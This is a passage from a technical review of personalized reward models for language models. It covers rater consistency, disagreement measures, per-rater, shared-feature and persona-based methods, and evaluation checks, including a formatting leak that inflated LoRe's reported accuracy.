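| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 68% to 80% |

The sample is very small. With 34 matches out of 46, a 95% confidence interval for the repeat rate runs from about 60% to 84%, so the ceiling for strong preferences could be from 60% to 91%. For slight preferences the interval runs from 41% to 74%, so participants may have repeated these choices no more often than chance. The true uncertainty is larger, because the 75 comparisons come from only ten people and one person's choices are not independent.

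The formula also assumes that people do not remember their first choice. People who remember it will repeat it more often than their preferences warrant, and the ceiling will come out too high. If people's preferences changed over the three days, the ceiling will come out too low for predictions made at the time.

The study's reward model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences correctly, which the researchers describe as approaching the 73.9% repeat rate. The model uses the same weights for everyone, although some of its inputs concern the user's memories. Since the ceiling could be as high as 85%, personalization could add up to 12 points. If the repeat rate were the ceiling, personalization could add almost nothing.

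Dong and colleagues define the room for personalization as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and raters' consistency, but they had no repeated judgments from real people to measure that consistency. They suggested that it probably does not exceed 0.9, citing the reliability that psychologists look for in surveys. A repeat rate of 90% would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%, well above what the ten participants' answers imply.

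### Why disagreement overstates personal taste

Most datasets have no repeated judgments, so researchers measure disagreement between raters instead. Dong and colleagues calculated how often at least one rater dissents from the majority, how often at least 30% do, and how often each rater agrees with it. They did this for P-SOUPS, PersonalLLM and the five workers in Reddit TL;DR. Each of their eight PersonalLLM raters follows a single reward model.

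| Measure | P-SOUPS (simulated) | Reddit TL;DR (real) | PersonalLLM (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Comparisons with any dissent | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Comparisons where at least 30% dissent | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| How often a rater matches the majority | 51% to 59% | 81% to 87% | 33% to 93% |
| Consistency | Perfect | Unknown | Perfect |

PersonalLLM has more comparisons with some disagreement among raters than TL;DR, but fewer with a lot of disagreement. The PersonalLLM rater who matches the majority least often does so 33% of the time, and so usually prefers the response the majority rejects. The raters in P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM are simulated and always judge the same comparison the same way, so all of their disagreement comes from differences in individual preference.

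This is not so for real raters. Five people with identical tastes, and so no individual preferences to predict, could produce figures close to those for TL;DR. Suppose they all judged every comparison, agreeing completely on 48% and tossing coins on the other 52% because they were indifferent. At least one of them would dissent on 49% of comparisons, and they would split three to two on 33%. Each would match the majority 84% of the time, partly because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority. The TL;DR raters may well have different tastes, but the disagreement measures alone do not show it.

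Dong and colleagues then trained or tested eight methods on each dataset. The table gives their accuracy with the largest amount of training data.

| Method | P-SOUPS | Reddit TL;DR | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf reward model | 51% | 65% | 62% |
| Pooled model | 49% | 64% | 74% |
| Language model shown three of the rater's past comparisons | 48% | 49% | 51% |
| One model with the rater's ID added to the prompt | 50% | 61% | 72% |
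| Separate model for each rater | 80% | 62% | 86% |
| Variational preference learning, which summarizes a rater's comparisons as a hidden variable | 62% | 64% | 74% |
| Group preference optimization, which learns to predict from a few examples | 51% | 59% | 81% |
| Shared model with a learned vector for each rater | 86% | 68% | 88% |

The best method beat the pooled model by 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on TL;DR, which is the order you would expect from how much room each dataset leaves for personalization. On P-SOUPS, the raters' opposing instructions cancel out, so the pooled model does no better than guessing and has about 51 points of room below a ceiling of 100%. On PersonalLLM, the room is 26 points. On TL;DR, it is unknown because nobody measured the workers' consistency, but it is probably small, since the workers mostly agree with each other and five of the six personalized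 methods did no better than the pooled model.

Dong and colleagues describe the correlation between gains and room as strong, but it rests on three datasets, and the two with a lot of room both have simulated raters. Room also did not guarantee a gain. On P-SOUPS, which had the most room, three of the personalized methods stayed within two points of 50%.

An average over raters can also hide which raters' predictions have the most room to improve. On PersonalLLM, the pooled model was right between 73% and 86% of the time for six of the eight raters, 58% for the seventh, and 35% for the eighth, who usually disagrees with the majority. Learning a vector for each rater raised accuracy by 30 points for the seventh rater and 22 for the dissenting rater, but by 3 points or less for three of the others. Using separate models raised accuracy by 36 points for the dissenting rater but lowered it by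 2 and 5 points for two raters whom the pooled model already predicted well.

### Personal rankings of chatbots

Personal taste should also affect which chatbots people prefer. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of the 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted in at least 25 comparisons. They then compared each user's ranking with the one based on everyone's votes, leaving out models that the user had not judged. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

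Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the models using Elo and separate Bradley–Terry fits. Elo starts every model at the same rating and moves the ratings by up to 32 points after each vote. With Elo, the average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43, and individual correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.90. With Bradley–Terry, the average was 0.04, and 57% of users had correlations below 0.1. They conclude that overall rankings fail to capture individual preferences for most users.

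But users with identical tastes would also produce different rankings from so few votes. Users submitted 59 queries on average, and the dataset covers 20 models, so a typical user saw each model about six times. A model's win rate over six votes has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. If the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, rankings from six votes per model would correlate at roughly 0.44 with the true ranking, even if everyone agreed about it. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the correlation would be about 0.59. This rough calculation ignores ties and the strength of opponents, but it shows that noise could explain most of the disagreement behind the average correlation of 0.43.

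The gap between 0.43 and 0.04 supports the same conclusion, since both figures come from the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences. A more likely explanation is that it is less stable with little data. If a user never votes against a model, the Bradley–Terry score that best fits the votes is infinitely high, and if a model loses its only two comparisons, the score is infinitely low. Elo limits how far a few votes can move a rating.

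A split-half test would help settle the matter. Researchers would randomly split each user's votes in half, rank the models using each half, and check whether a user's two rankings are more alike than rankings from different users' halves. If all users had the same tastes, there would be no difference on average. Gârbacea and colleagues do not report this test or a simulation of users with identical tastes.

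They did find that a user's topics and writing style helped to predict their ratings of the models. The error was 35% lower for Elo and 12% lower for Bradley–Terry than when predicting the average for everyone. However, they chose the predictor's design using the same 18 users they tested it on, which tends to make results look better than they are. A pooled reward model could also pick up some of these differences from the prompts.

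### Telling a careless rater from an unusual one

A rater who often disagrees with the majority may have unusual preferences or may not be paying attention. Filtering out such raters can remove noise, but it can also remove the most valuable data for personalization.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a filter for companies that occasionally ask chatbot users to choose between two answers. The company generates one answer with a stronger model, A, and the other with a weaker model, B. If p is the proportion of people who would prefer A's answer, user j picks it with probability

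1/2 + η_j · (p − 1/2),

where η_j is the user's attentiveness. A fully attentive user has η = 1 and picks A with probability p, and a user with η = 0 tosses a coin. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness is distributed across users, infers each person's level from how often they chose A, and discards the choices of those who seem careless.

How often a user picks A is not enough to separate attentiveness from preference. In Cai and Li's example, a user who picks A 60% of the time could be fully attentive, with questions on which A really wins 60% of the time, or inattentive (η = 0.2), with questions on which A would always win. Cai and Li therefore assume that A's win rate is the same for all users and that the company knows it from a small sample judged by experts. They consider this assumption mild and suggest grouping users or taking the prompts into account when it fails.

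Filtering on this assumption removes the individual preferences that personalization researchers want to measure. Suppose A wins 70% of the time overall because most people like its longer answers. Someone who reads both answers carefully but likes short ones may prefer B half the time, and the filter will treat this person as careless. The remaining raters will agree with each other more than the original group did, so researchers will underestimate how much individual preference there is to predict.

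Repeated judgments can separate the two cases, because a coin-tosser repeats a choice half the time and an attentive person with unusual tastes does so more often. If attentive people repeat 68% of their choices, as the ten retest participants did, it takes about 30 repeated comparisons for the difference from 50% to be twice its standard error. The second showing should swap the answers' positions. Otherwise, someone who always clicks the left answer will appear perfectly consistent. Cai and Li note that a chatbot company can't require its users to repeat judgments, so this method works better in paid studies.

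Without repeated comparisons, researchers can fit a model to some of a rater's choices and test it on the rest. Random choices can't be predicted better than 50% of the time, so higher accuracy means the rater is following some rule, possibly one as simple as choosing the longer answer. Researchers can also check how often a rater agrees with the majority. A rater who picks at random will agree about half the time, so one who agrees only a third of the time over many comparisons either has contrary preferences or has misunderstood which button to press.

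## Fitting a reward model to one rater

A typical rater in PRISM or Community Alignment made fewer than a hundred judgments. A reward model built on even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than one person's choices can determine. Every personalized reward model therefore gets most of its parameters from a pretrained language model, other raters' comparisons, or both. The more a model relies on other raters' comparisons, the fewer a new person has to make, and the harder it becomes to represent someone who resembles none of those raters.

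### A separate model for each rater

A separate reward model can be trained for each person on that person's comparisons alone. Dong and colleagues started each one from Llama-2-7B, Meta's seven-billion-parameter language model, so it could already process language but had not been trained on preferences. Given enough comparisons, such a model can fit any taste, including one that nobody else has. This is probably why separate models did best for the dissenting rater in PersonalLLM.

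Fitting a reward model to one rater works badly with few comparisons. Much of what a rater likes is what everyone likes, such as relevant and correct answers, but the model has to learn even this from one person's choices. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) write in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that the method usually takes thousands of comparisons per person, and that training and maintaining a model for every user is expensive.

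This method requires collecting comparisons from each new rater and training another model. Dong and colleagues tried two shortcuts with PersonalLLM's simulated raters. Using the model of the most similar existing rater did only slightly better than using the pooled model. Fine-tuning the pooled model for one pass over the new rater's 30 to 300 comparisons did clearly worse than group preference optimization, which takes a rater's comparisons as input and needs no retraining.

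Fine-tuning a separate reward model for each rater can also make it worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already did well on both, fine-tuned it on individual raters, and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores good answers above bad ones. Its safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20% with the simulated raters of P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, but hardly changed with the real Reddit TL;DR workers. Training on a rater's choices between friendly and unfriendly answers does nothing to preserve the model's ability to recognize safe ones.

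### A learned vector for each rater

The easiest way to share one model among raters is to put each rater's ID in the prompt and train on everyone's comparisons, but this brought no real improvement in Dong and colleagues' tests. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* instead represents each rater by an embedding, a list of numbers learned along with the rest of the model. The embedding can be used as a soft prompt, placed in front of the text as if it were a few extra words, although its numbers need not match any real word. It can also be used as the model's last layer, so that the score is the sum of the language model's internal numbers for the response, each multiplied by the matching number in the embedding.

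Rater i's embedding has a generic part, the same for everyone, and a personal offset:

e_i = e_0 + o_i.

For each comparison, the training penalty mixes a prediction that uses the rater's own embedding with one that uses only the generic part:

−α log σ( r_i(x, chosen) − r_i(x, rejected) ) − (1 − α) log σ( r_0(x, chosen) − r_0(x, rejected) ).

Here r_i is the score with rater i's embedding, r_0 is the score with the generic embedding e_0, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Each comparison therefore trains the model with both embeddings, and the generic term trains e_0 to give sensible predictions for raters the model hasn't seen.

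The researchers tested the idea with simulated raters. They took the ten Reddit TL;DR workers with the most comparisons and replaced their real choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. They trained a language model on these choices with direct preference optimization. Instead of using a reward model, they scored each summary by how much the training had raised its probability.

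| Version | Accuracy for the seven who prefer longer summaries | Accuracy for the three who prefer shorter ones | Accuracy for new raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 75% | 25% | 55% |
| Generic part plus personal offset | 89% | 94% | 55% |
| Mix of five shared vectors | 89% | 95% | 55% |
| Mix of two shared vectors | 82% | 51% | 55% |

The two mixed versions use a more economical embedding,

e_i = w_i1 v_1 + … + w_iK v_K,

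in which all raters share the K vectors and only the K weights belong to one person. Kirk and colleagues used this version with the real participants of PRISM. Their soft prompt has the length of ten words, which in the language model they used, Llama 3.1-8B, comes to 40,960 numbers. The mix replaces these with K weights per person.

The version with two shared vectors was right only 51% of the time for the raters who like short summaries, with large differences among the three. Two vectors should be enough for two opposite tastes, one for each, so training probably got stuck before it found the right vectors.

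Setting α to 1, which drops the generic term, raised accuracy for the ten known raters from 91% to 94% but made accuracy for new raters swing widely during training. A new rater starts with e_0, so the model predicts their choices no better than a pooled model would (last column of the table). To do better, developers have to fit an embedding to the new rater's comparisons, and with a soft prompt each fitting step runs through the whole language model. Sharing a model also works less well for unusual raters, as learned vectors helped PersonalLLM's dissenting rater less than separate models did.

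### Shared features with personal weights

When the embedding acts as the last layer, it needs one number for each of the thousands that the language model computes for a response. Most of these have little to do with what people disagree about. In 2025 three groups proposed that the shared model should compute only a few features of each response, and that raters should differ in how they weight them. Barreto and colleagues call this a reward-feature model. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, and Shenfeld and colleagues, whose version is called PReF, use the same formula:

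r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_ud φ_d(x, y).

Film recommenders have long worked this way, with a few numbers for each film and a few for each customer. A film service can store the numbers for every film in its catalogue, but nobody can store them for every possible answer to every possible prompt, so here a neural network computes an answer's numbers from the text.

Suppose answers have two features, length and directness, and someone asks whether to accept a job offer. Answer A is long and cautious, with a length of 2.0 and a directness of 0.5. Answer B is short and blunt, with a length of 0.5 and a directness of 1.5. Ana likes long answers and mildly likes direct ones, while Ben likes direct answers and dislikes long ones.

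| Rater | Weight on length | Weight on directness | Score of A | Score of B | A's lead | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Ben | −0.6 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.9 | −1.7 | 15% |

Ana's score for A is 1.0 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.25, which is 1.0 higher than her score for B, so the predicted probability that she chooses A is σ(1.0) = 73%. A pooled model trained on equal numbers of choices from both raters would give A a probability of 44% and predict that both choose B. It would be right 56% of the time on this comparison, against 79% for the personalized model.

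Learned features have no labels such as "length." If the first feature were length plus directness, and the second length minus directness, Ana's weights would be 0.75 and 0.25 and every prediction would stay the same. Barreto and colleagues expect the simple formula to make the features easier to interpret, but many sets of features give the same predictions, and the data alone don't determine which set training will find.

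**Adding a new rater.** Developers freeze the features and fit only the weights. Let z be the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. With φ frozen, z is a list of d known numbers, and the probability of the choice that the rater made is σ(w · z). The best weights are those that minimize

Σ log( 1 + e^(−w · z) )

over the rater's comparisons. This is logistic regression, one of the most common methods in statistics, with d unknowns.

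If Ben is new and his weights start at zero, the model gives each of his choices a probability of 50%. He picks B over A, so z = (−1.5, 1.0). One fitting step changes his weights by some fraction of (1 − 0.5) × z = (−0.75, 0.5), which lowers his weight on length and raises his weight on directness. As the predicted probability of a choice rises toward 1, the first factor shrinks toward zero, so choices the model already predicts well barely move the weights. The penalty is convex (shaped like a bowl), so the final weights don't depend on the starting weights.

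With only a few comparisons, the fitted weights can grow without limit. If Ben has picked the shorter answer every time, a more negative weight on length always makes his choices more probable, so the fitted weight goes to minus infinity. Shenfeld and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The penalty pulls a new rater's weights toward zero, which represents no preferences, rather than toward the average rater's weights. Eldagla and colleagues split the weights into a shared part and a personal part, which avoids this pull toward zero preferences if the penalty falls only on the personal part.

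Shenfeld and colleagues also choose which comparison to show a new rater next. They add up the Fisher information from the comparisons so far, which is a matrix when there are several features, and find the combination of features for which that information is smallest. They then steer a language model to write two answers at opposite ends of that combination. If all of Ben's comparisons have paired a long answer with an equally direct short one, the next should pair two answers of the same length, one direct and one not.

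Learning the shared features and the raters' weights together is much harder than learning the weights alone, because the score multiplies one by the other. The penalty then has many local minima, where training can stop before finding anything useful about the raters, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that results varied a lot between runs. To get a better starting point, they put the choices in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each comparison, and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the few patterns that best reproduce a table. They then refined the features and weights with the usual training.

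This starting point requires several raters to judge the same comparisons. In PRISM, nearly every column would contain only one person's choice, so the decomposition would pick out individual raters instead of patterns they share.

Bose and colleagues keep an existing reward model frozen and learn only a linear map from its 4,096 internal numbers to a handful of features. They average the penalty within each rater before summing across raters, so people who made many comparisons don't dominate the features.

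Barreto and colleagues warn that a model with too many features in effect becomes a set of separate models, one per rater, and its features stop being useful for new raters. If the model has too few, some tastes have no feature to represent them, and a new rater with one of those tastes gains nothing by making more comparisons.

### Weights that cannot be negative

Bose and colleagues require each rater's weights to be nonnegative and sum to 1. The weights can then be read as shares, such as 70% for one feature and 30% for another, but they can't represent Ben's dislike of length, which would need a negative weight. The closest allowed weights put everything on directness. These give A a 27% chance of being preferred to B, which still correctly favors B. But when two answers are equally direct and one is longer by 1.5, Ben prefers the shorter one 71% of the time, and no allowed weights can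 give it more than a 50% chance.

A model can get around this by learning an extra feature. Suppose it has three features, equal to 2 × length, 2 × directness and −2 × (length + directness). Ben's weights are then 0, 0.7 and 0.3, which still add up to 1 and give −0.6 on length and 0.8 on directness, as before. In general, if raters can like or dislike each of d traits, a model whose weights can't be negative needs at least d + 1 features to represent every rater, whereas one with unrestricted weights needs d.

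PersonalLLM can't reveal this cost, because its simulated raters also have positive weights that add up to 1.

### Features learned with and without rater identities

If an ordinary pooled model already computed the right features, developers could skip the difficult joint training and refit only the model's last layer to a new rater's comparisons. Barreto and colleagues tested this shortcut with simulated raters.

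The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with 60,829 training comparisons and 985 test comparisons. Programs measured 13 traits of each response, such as its length, its number of adverbs, and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated rater likes or dislikes each trait, so 8,192 different raters are possible. A rater always picks the response with the higher total across the traits. The models received the raters' choices but not the 13 traits. After training, each model received ten comparisons from each of 500 new raters and predicted their choices on the test set.

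The reward-feature model, with 32 learned features, correctly predicted raters' preferences about 70% of the time. Refitting the pooled model's last layer did not improve its predictions. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without rater identities cannot capture how these raters differ.

Their explanation makes sense for this population. If half of the raters like adverbs and half dislike them, adverbs make no difference to the average choice, so counting them doesn't help a pooled model predict choices. Consistent with this, the pooled model got worse as the researchers made the raters' tastes more varied, while the reward-feature model with at least 32 features barely got worse.

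However, the two models in the test differ in both their features and the number of weights refitted. Both use Gemma 2B, a small Google language model whose last layer has 2,048 inputs, so the refitted pooled model had 2,048 weights to adjust from ten comparisons, while the reward-feature model had 32. The pooled model's features may have contained the necessary information, but spread over too many numbers to be recovered from ten comparisons. Compressing those 2,048 numbers to 32 before refitting would help to separate the two effects. LoRe depends on pooled features containing at least some of this information, because its own features are a linear map of a frozen reward model trained without rater identities. It can therefore capture only tastes that the frozen model's features already reflect.

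The simulated raters also follow the same kind of formula as the reward-feature model, a weighted sum of traits. A more flexible design, which feeds the rater's vector into a small neural network with three or five layers, did poorly, probably because it had too many parameters to fit with ten comparisons.

In a second test, the raters were existing reward models, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM. Barreto and colleagues kept only comparisons on which at least three raters disagreed with the majority. They trained on all but one rater, then predicted the held-out rater's preferences from 50 of its choices. The reward-feature model matched or beat both pooled versions in most cases. The researchers describe these raters as groups of real users because the reward models were trained on human judgments, but the models made all the choices in this test.

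### Raters as points and distributions

In the methods so far, a rater prefers either more of a feature or less of it. Some people want an answer of medium length. *PAL* (2024) handles this with the ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Each rater has a point a in the same space as the responses, and prefers whichever response is nearer to it:

P(prefers y to y′) = σ( |f(y′) − a|² − |f(y) − a|² ),

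where f(y) is the position that a neural network assigns to the response. If a rater's ideal length is 2, in hundreds of words, then answers of length 1, 2 and 4 lie at squared distances of 1, 0 and 4. The rater prefers the middle answer to the longest 98% of the time, and the shortest to the longest 95% of the time.

The model is closer to shared features than it looks. Expanding the square gives a score of

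−|f(y) − a|² = 2a · f(y) − |f(y)|² − |a|².

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels when two responses are compared. The remaining score is a weighted sum of features, with personal weights 2a, plus a term that is the same for every rater.

To reduce the data needed, the model places each rater's point at a weighted average of K shared prototypes, again with positive weights that add up to 1. This restriction is less limiting than in LoRe, because one prototype can sit among short answers and another among long ones, with Ben's point near the first. The method fails for a rater whose ideal lies outside the region between the prototypes. Adding a new rater means fitting K weights. Bose and colleagues show that, in a variant where the ideal point depends on the prompt, the formula reduces to shared features with positive weights.

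Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, object that all of these methods estimate each new rater's weights from that rater's few comparisons alone, and return a single estimate with no measure of its uncertainty. An alternative is to train a network, called an encoder, on data from many raters so that it can turn a few comparisons directly into a description of the person who made them.

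*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduced such an encoder for reward models. The encoder takes a rater's comparisons and returns a bell curve, with a mean and a variance, for each of several hidden numbers. A second network scores a response using values drawn from those curves. Training penalizes both wrong predictions and curves that stray from a standard one common to all raters. Because the values are drawn at random, the second network learns to give sensible scores throughout the hidden space, including the parts where new raters may fall. The model can then handle a new rater with one pass through the encoder and no further fitting.

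The characteristic failure of this design is posterior collapse. When each person has made only a few comparisons, describing them accurately improves the predictions very little, so training favors an encoder that returns the standard curve for everyone. The second network then learns to ignore the encoder's output, leaving a pooled model. Similarly, Bose and colleagues found that giving the encoder more examples from new raters barely changed its description of them.

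Lee and colleagues combine the encoder with shared features. Their encoder turns each comparison into its own bell curve and then merges the curves, counting the narrow ones more heavily:

μ_u = Σ( μ_i / σ_i² ) / Σ( 1 / σ_i² ),  σ_u² = 1 / Σ( 1 / σ_i² ).

They then measure how far the merged curve lies from each of K shared curves, one for each feature, and convert the distances into positive weights that add up to 1, with the nearest curve getting the largest weight. To discourage collapse, training pulls raters toward the K shared curves instead of a single standard one. When the researchers switched back to the standard curve, accuracy on PersonalLLM's most varied simulated raters fell from 95.3% to 91.7%.

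The merging formula reduces the variance with every comparison, even if the comparisons contradict each other. If two comparisons place a rater at +1 and −1, each with a variance of 1, the merged curve has a variance of 0.5, the same as if both had placed the rater at +1. This is a weakness because Lee and colleagues say that the variance should reflect mixed preferences as well as scarce data.

They also make the model less confident when a rater's features favor different responses. If one feature has 75% of the weight and favors the first response by 2, and the other has 25% and favors the second by 2, the weighted average lead is 1, which would normally mean a 73% probability that the rater prefers the first response. Their adjustment lowers it to 66%. The adjustment never reverses a prediction, so it can improve accuracy only through its effect on training.

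Lee and colleagues used the same small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, for every method they tested. These results are for PersonalLLM's most varied simulated raters.

| Method | Known raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| Variational preference learning | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| PAL | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| LoRe | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| PReF | 94.4% | 81.1% |
| Lee and colleagues' model | 95.6% | 95.1% |

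PReF, whose weights are unrestricted, fits known raters well but scores nine points below the pooled model on new ones. LoRe avoids this drop but never matches the pooled model. The winning model's designers ran the comparison, and these raters have the positive weights the model assumes, so its lead may be smaller elsewhere.

Its encoder is also faster, taking 0.6 milliseconds per new rater, while the methods that fit weights take 83 to 114. Lee and colleagues calculate that adding a million users would take under ten minutes instead of more than 30 hours. Both are negligible compared with the time a million people would spend making the comparisons.

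### Language models that read the rater's history

A language model can also read a rater's past choices as text and predict the next one, without fitting any parameters to that rater. It relies on what it learned in training about which preferences tend to go together in other people. Adding a new rater only requires a new prompt.

Simply showing a language model some of a rater's choices has done badly. Barreto and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten choices by each of their simulated raters, and both models predicted the raters' preferences no better than chance. Those raters cared about things like the number of adverbs, which few readers would guess from ten examples, and the models date from 2024. Real people's tastes may be easier to put into words.

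Ryan and colleagues say real data is difficult to use because each person has made few comparisons, often between 5 and 15, and a comparison doesn't show why the person made that choice. Someone who picked a short, friendly, accurate answer may have cared about any of those three qualities. Their method, SynthesizeMe, generates possible reasons and checks them against comparisons held out from the same rater.

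1. A language model reads one of the rater's prompts and the two answers, without knowing anything about the rater. It explains which answer the rater might prefer and why, and then predicts the choice. The method discards explanations that led to the wrong prediction. It repeats this ten times with random subsets of the rater's comparisons, and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts the comparisons it set aside.
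2. The language model turns those explanations into a persona, a short written description of the rater. The researchers optimized the instructions for this step automatically on PRISM, and found that the same instructions also worked for Chatbot Arena users and for other language models.
3. The method repeats the first step with the persona in the prompt, again ten times, and keeps the most useful past comparisons as worked examples.

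The final prompt contains the persona and the examples. A language model can use it to judge new answers, and a fine-tuned reward model can take it as extra input. Anyone can read the persona to see what the method concluded about the rater, which is impossible with a list of weights.

The checks use very little data, which limits their reliability. Suppose ten sets of explanations are each tested on five comparisons that were set aside, and each predicts no better than a coin toss. If their errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one set gets four or five right. SynthesizeMe makes this kind of selection twice, so a persona can sound plausible and pass the check without describing the rater.

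*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains the language model for this job instead of relying on a prompt. The model reads a random selection of the rater's past comparisons, plus any preferences the rater has stated, and writes a persona suited to the current question. It then writes weighted criteria and scores each answer against them. The criteria for one person can differ between a quick question and a long conversation, which a fixed list of weights doesn't allow.

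Training has three stages. In the first, the model imitates another language model's evaluations, filtered to remove poor ones. In the second, it sees only the rater's past comparisons and is rewarded for scoring the chosen answer higher and for writing criteria that another language model judges to match the rater's stated preferences. This teaches it to infer preferences that new raters may never state. The third stage adds more and more comparisons that are difficult to predict, and rewards only correct predictions.

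At test time the model also consults other raters. It groups people by their written preference descriptions, finds the new rater's nearest neighbors, and scores each answer several times, using the rater's own history and the neighbors' histories. The final score is

(average score from the rater's own history) + (average score from similar raters' histories).

The researchers report that this adds about 3% to accuracy. However, the two averages count equally whether the rater has made five comparisons or five hundred. Equal weighting helps a new rater, but for someone with a long history and unusual tastes, half of the score still comes from people who only partly share those tastes. Each score also requires the model to write several long evaluations, while a shared-feature model needs one pass and a short sum.

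## Testing whether the personal part adds anything

A personalized model can beat its baseline without learning anyone's individual taste. For example, the test answers may have leaked into its training data, or the part of the model shared across raters may be better than the baseline. Each of the following checks rules out one such explanation.

| Check | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Split the data by conversation or prompt, not by pair | The model recognizes texts from its training data |
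| Train a pooled model on the same comparisons | The model has learned what these raters like as a group |
| Set the personal part to zero | The whole gain comes from the shared part |
| Score each rater with another rater's parameters | The personal parameters would work equally well for anyone |
| Plant a known personal signal | The method could not have found individual preferences even if they existed |
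| Report results for each rater | A good average hides people whom the model predicts badly |
| Calculate the sample size beforehand | The test is too small to tell a gain from chance |

### Keeping the test texts out of training

Four answers to one PRISM prompt yield six pairs. If researchers randomly assign 80% of pairs to training and 20% to testing, both answers in a test pair will also appear in training pairs about 92% of the time. A model that has learned that answer A beat B and that B beat C can predict that A beats C without knowing anything about the rater. Eldagla and colleagues point out that a trained model can memorize winners this way, while an untrained baseline cannot. In their tests on real raters, they held out whole turns, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for the final test.

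Splitting PRISM by turn can still leak test answers into the training data. The answer that a participant rated highest became part of the conversation, so the prompt for the second turn contains the winner of the first. If the first turn is in the test set and the second is in the training set, the training data reveals which answer won. Holding out whole conversations prevents this. In Community Alignment, where many people judged the same responses, researchers also need to hold out each test prompt for all raters. Otherwise the model may have trained on other people's judgments of the test pair.

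### The formatting fault in LoRe

Even a careful split between training and test data fails if something marks the right answer in both. This happened with LoRe, one of the shared-feature methods. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices correctly on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a pooled model.

When Eldagla and colleagues used the released code, held-out accuracy was about 98%. They found that the code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list. Rejected responses therefore reached the model inside brackets and quotation marks, so it could identify the chosen response from the formatting. The test pairs had the same fault, which inflated held-out accuracy.

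When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, accuracy fell to about 59%, which only matched the off-the-shelf reward model that LoRe starts from. In private correspondence, Bose and colleagues attributed the gap between the published and corrected results to the inconsistent formatting. Eldagla and colleagues do not explain why the published figure was 71% when the released code gave 98%.

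They also fixed code that extracted a column from an internal layer of the off-the-shelf model instead of its scoring layer. This error gave LoRe the wrong reference point and made the off-the-shelf baseline meaningless.

In a separate comparison on PRISM, *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported 63.0% for LoRe and 64.4% for a pooled model. LoRe was therefore 1.4 points behind, whereas its published advantage was 8.5 points.

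An accuracy of 98% is a warning sign, since the three-day retest suggested a ceiling of at most about 80%. The other checks would also have caught the fault. A pooled model trained on the same files could have learned to use the brackets just as easily, leaving almost no gain from personalization. Swapping raters' weights would have made little difference, since brackets mark the rejected response for every rater. The easiest precaution is to read the exact text the model receives for a few chosen and rejected responses.

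### Training with and without the personal part

The pooled model should have the same training comparisons, starting model and amount of tuning as the personalized one, because a difference in any of these can favor either model. Ryan and colleagues trained their pooled model on the unfiltered Chatbot Arena and PRISM data, since it does not need user histories. Their footnote does not list the three earlier personalized methods among the models trained on this larger set, so the pooled model may outperform those methods partly because it had more data. Ma and colleagues made a more even comparison by training one reward model with a written summary of the user and one without it, under the same settings.

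Eldagla and colleagues found that changing only the random starting values for training moved accuracy by about 3 points, while the settings they were comparing differed by about 0.1 points. They therefore used the same starting values for every version when choosing settings, and repeated the main experiment with five sets of starting values.

After training, researchers can set every rater's personal part to zero, as Eldagla and colleagues did. For LoRe, which has no separate personal part, they can give everyone the average rater's weights instead.

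Hiding the personal part from a trained model requires no retraining, but it can exaggerate what that part adds, because the rest of the model has learned to rely on it. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with a language model that sorted news articles into 15 categories using six items from each user's history. Hiding the history from the trained model lowered its accuracy by 4.8 points, but a model trained without any history was only 2.3 points less accurate than the one trained with it. More than half of the 4.8-point drop therefore came from removing an input the model had learned to rely on.

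When accuracy does not fall, it may also be because the training penalty kept the personal part too small to matter. Eldagla and colleagues tested this by refitting their model with nine penalty strengths, including zero, and found that the personal part made no measurable contribution at any of them.

### Scoring a rater with someone else's parameters

If a model has learned individual tastes, it should predict Ana's preferences better with her own parameters than with Ben's. Eldagla and colleagues found that a rater's own parameters did 40 points better than another rater's for simulated raters with known tastes, but about the same for real raters.

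Researchers must swap raters' parameters after training, because if they swap rater IDs beforehand, the model learns each person's tastes under a different ID. Romanova and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model with each user's history replaced by a similar user's. It reached 78.9% accuracy, close to the 79.4% of a model trained on users' own histories. Each user always had the same substitute history, so the model could have used it as an ID.

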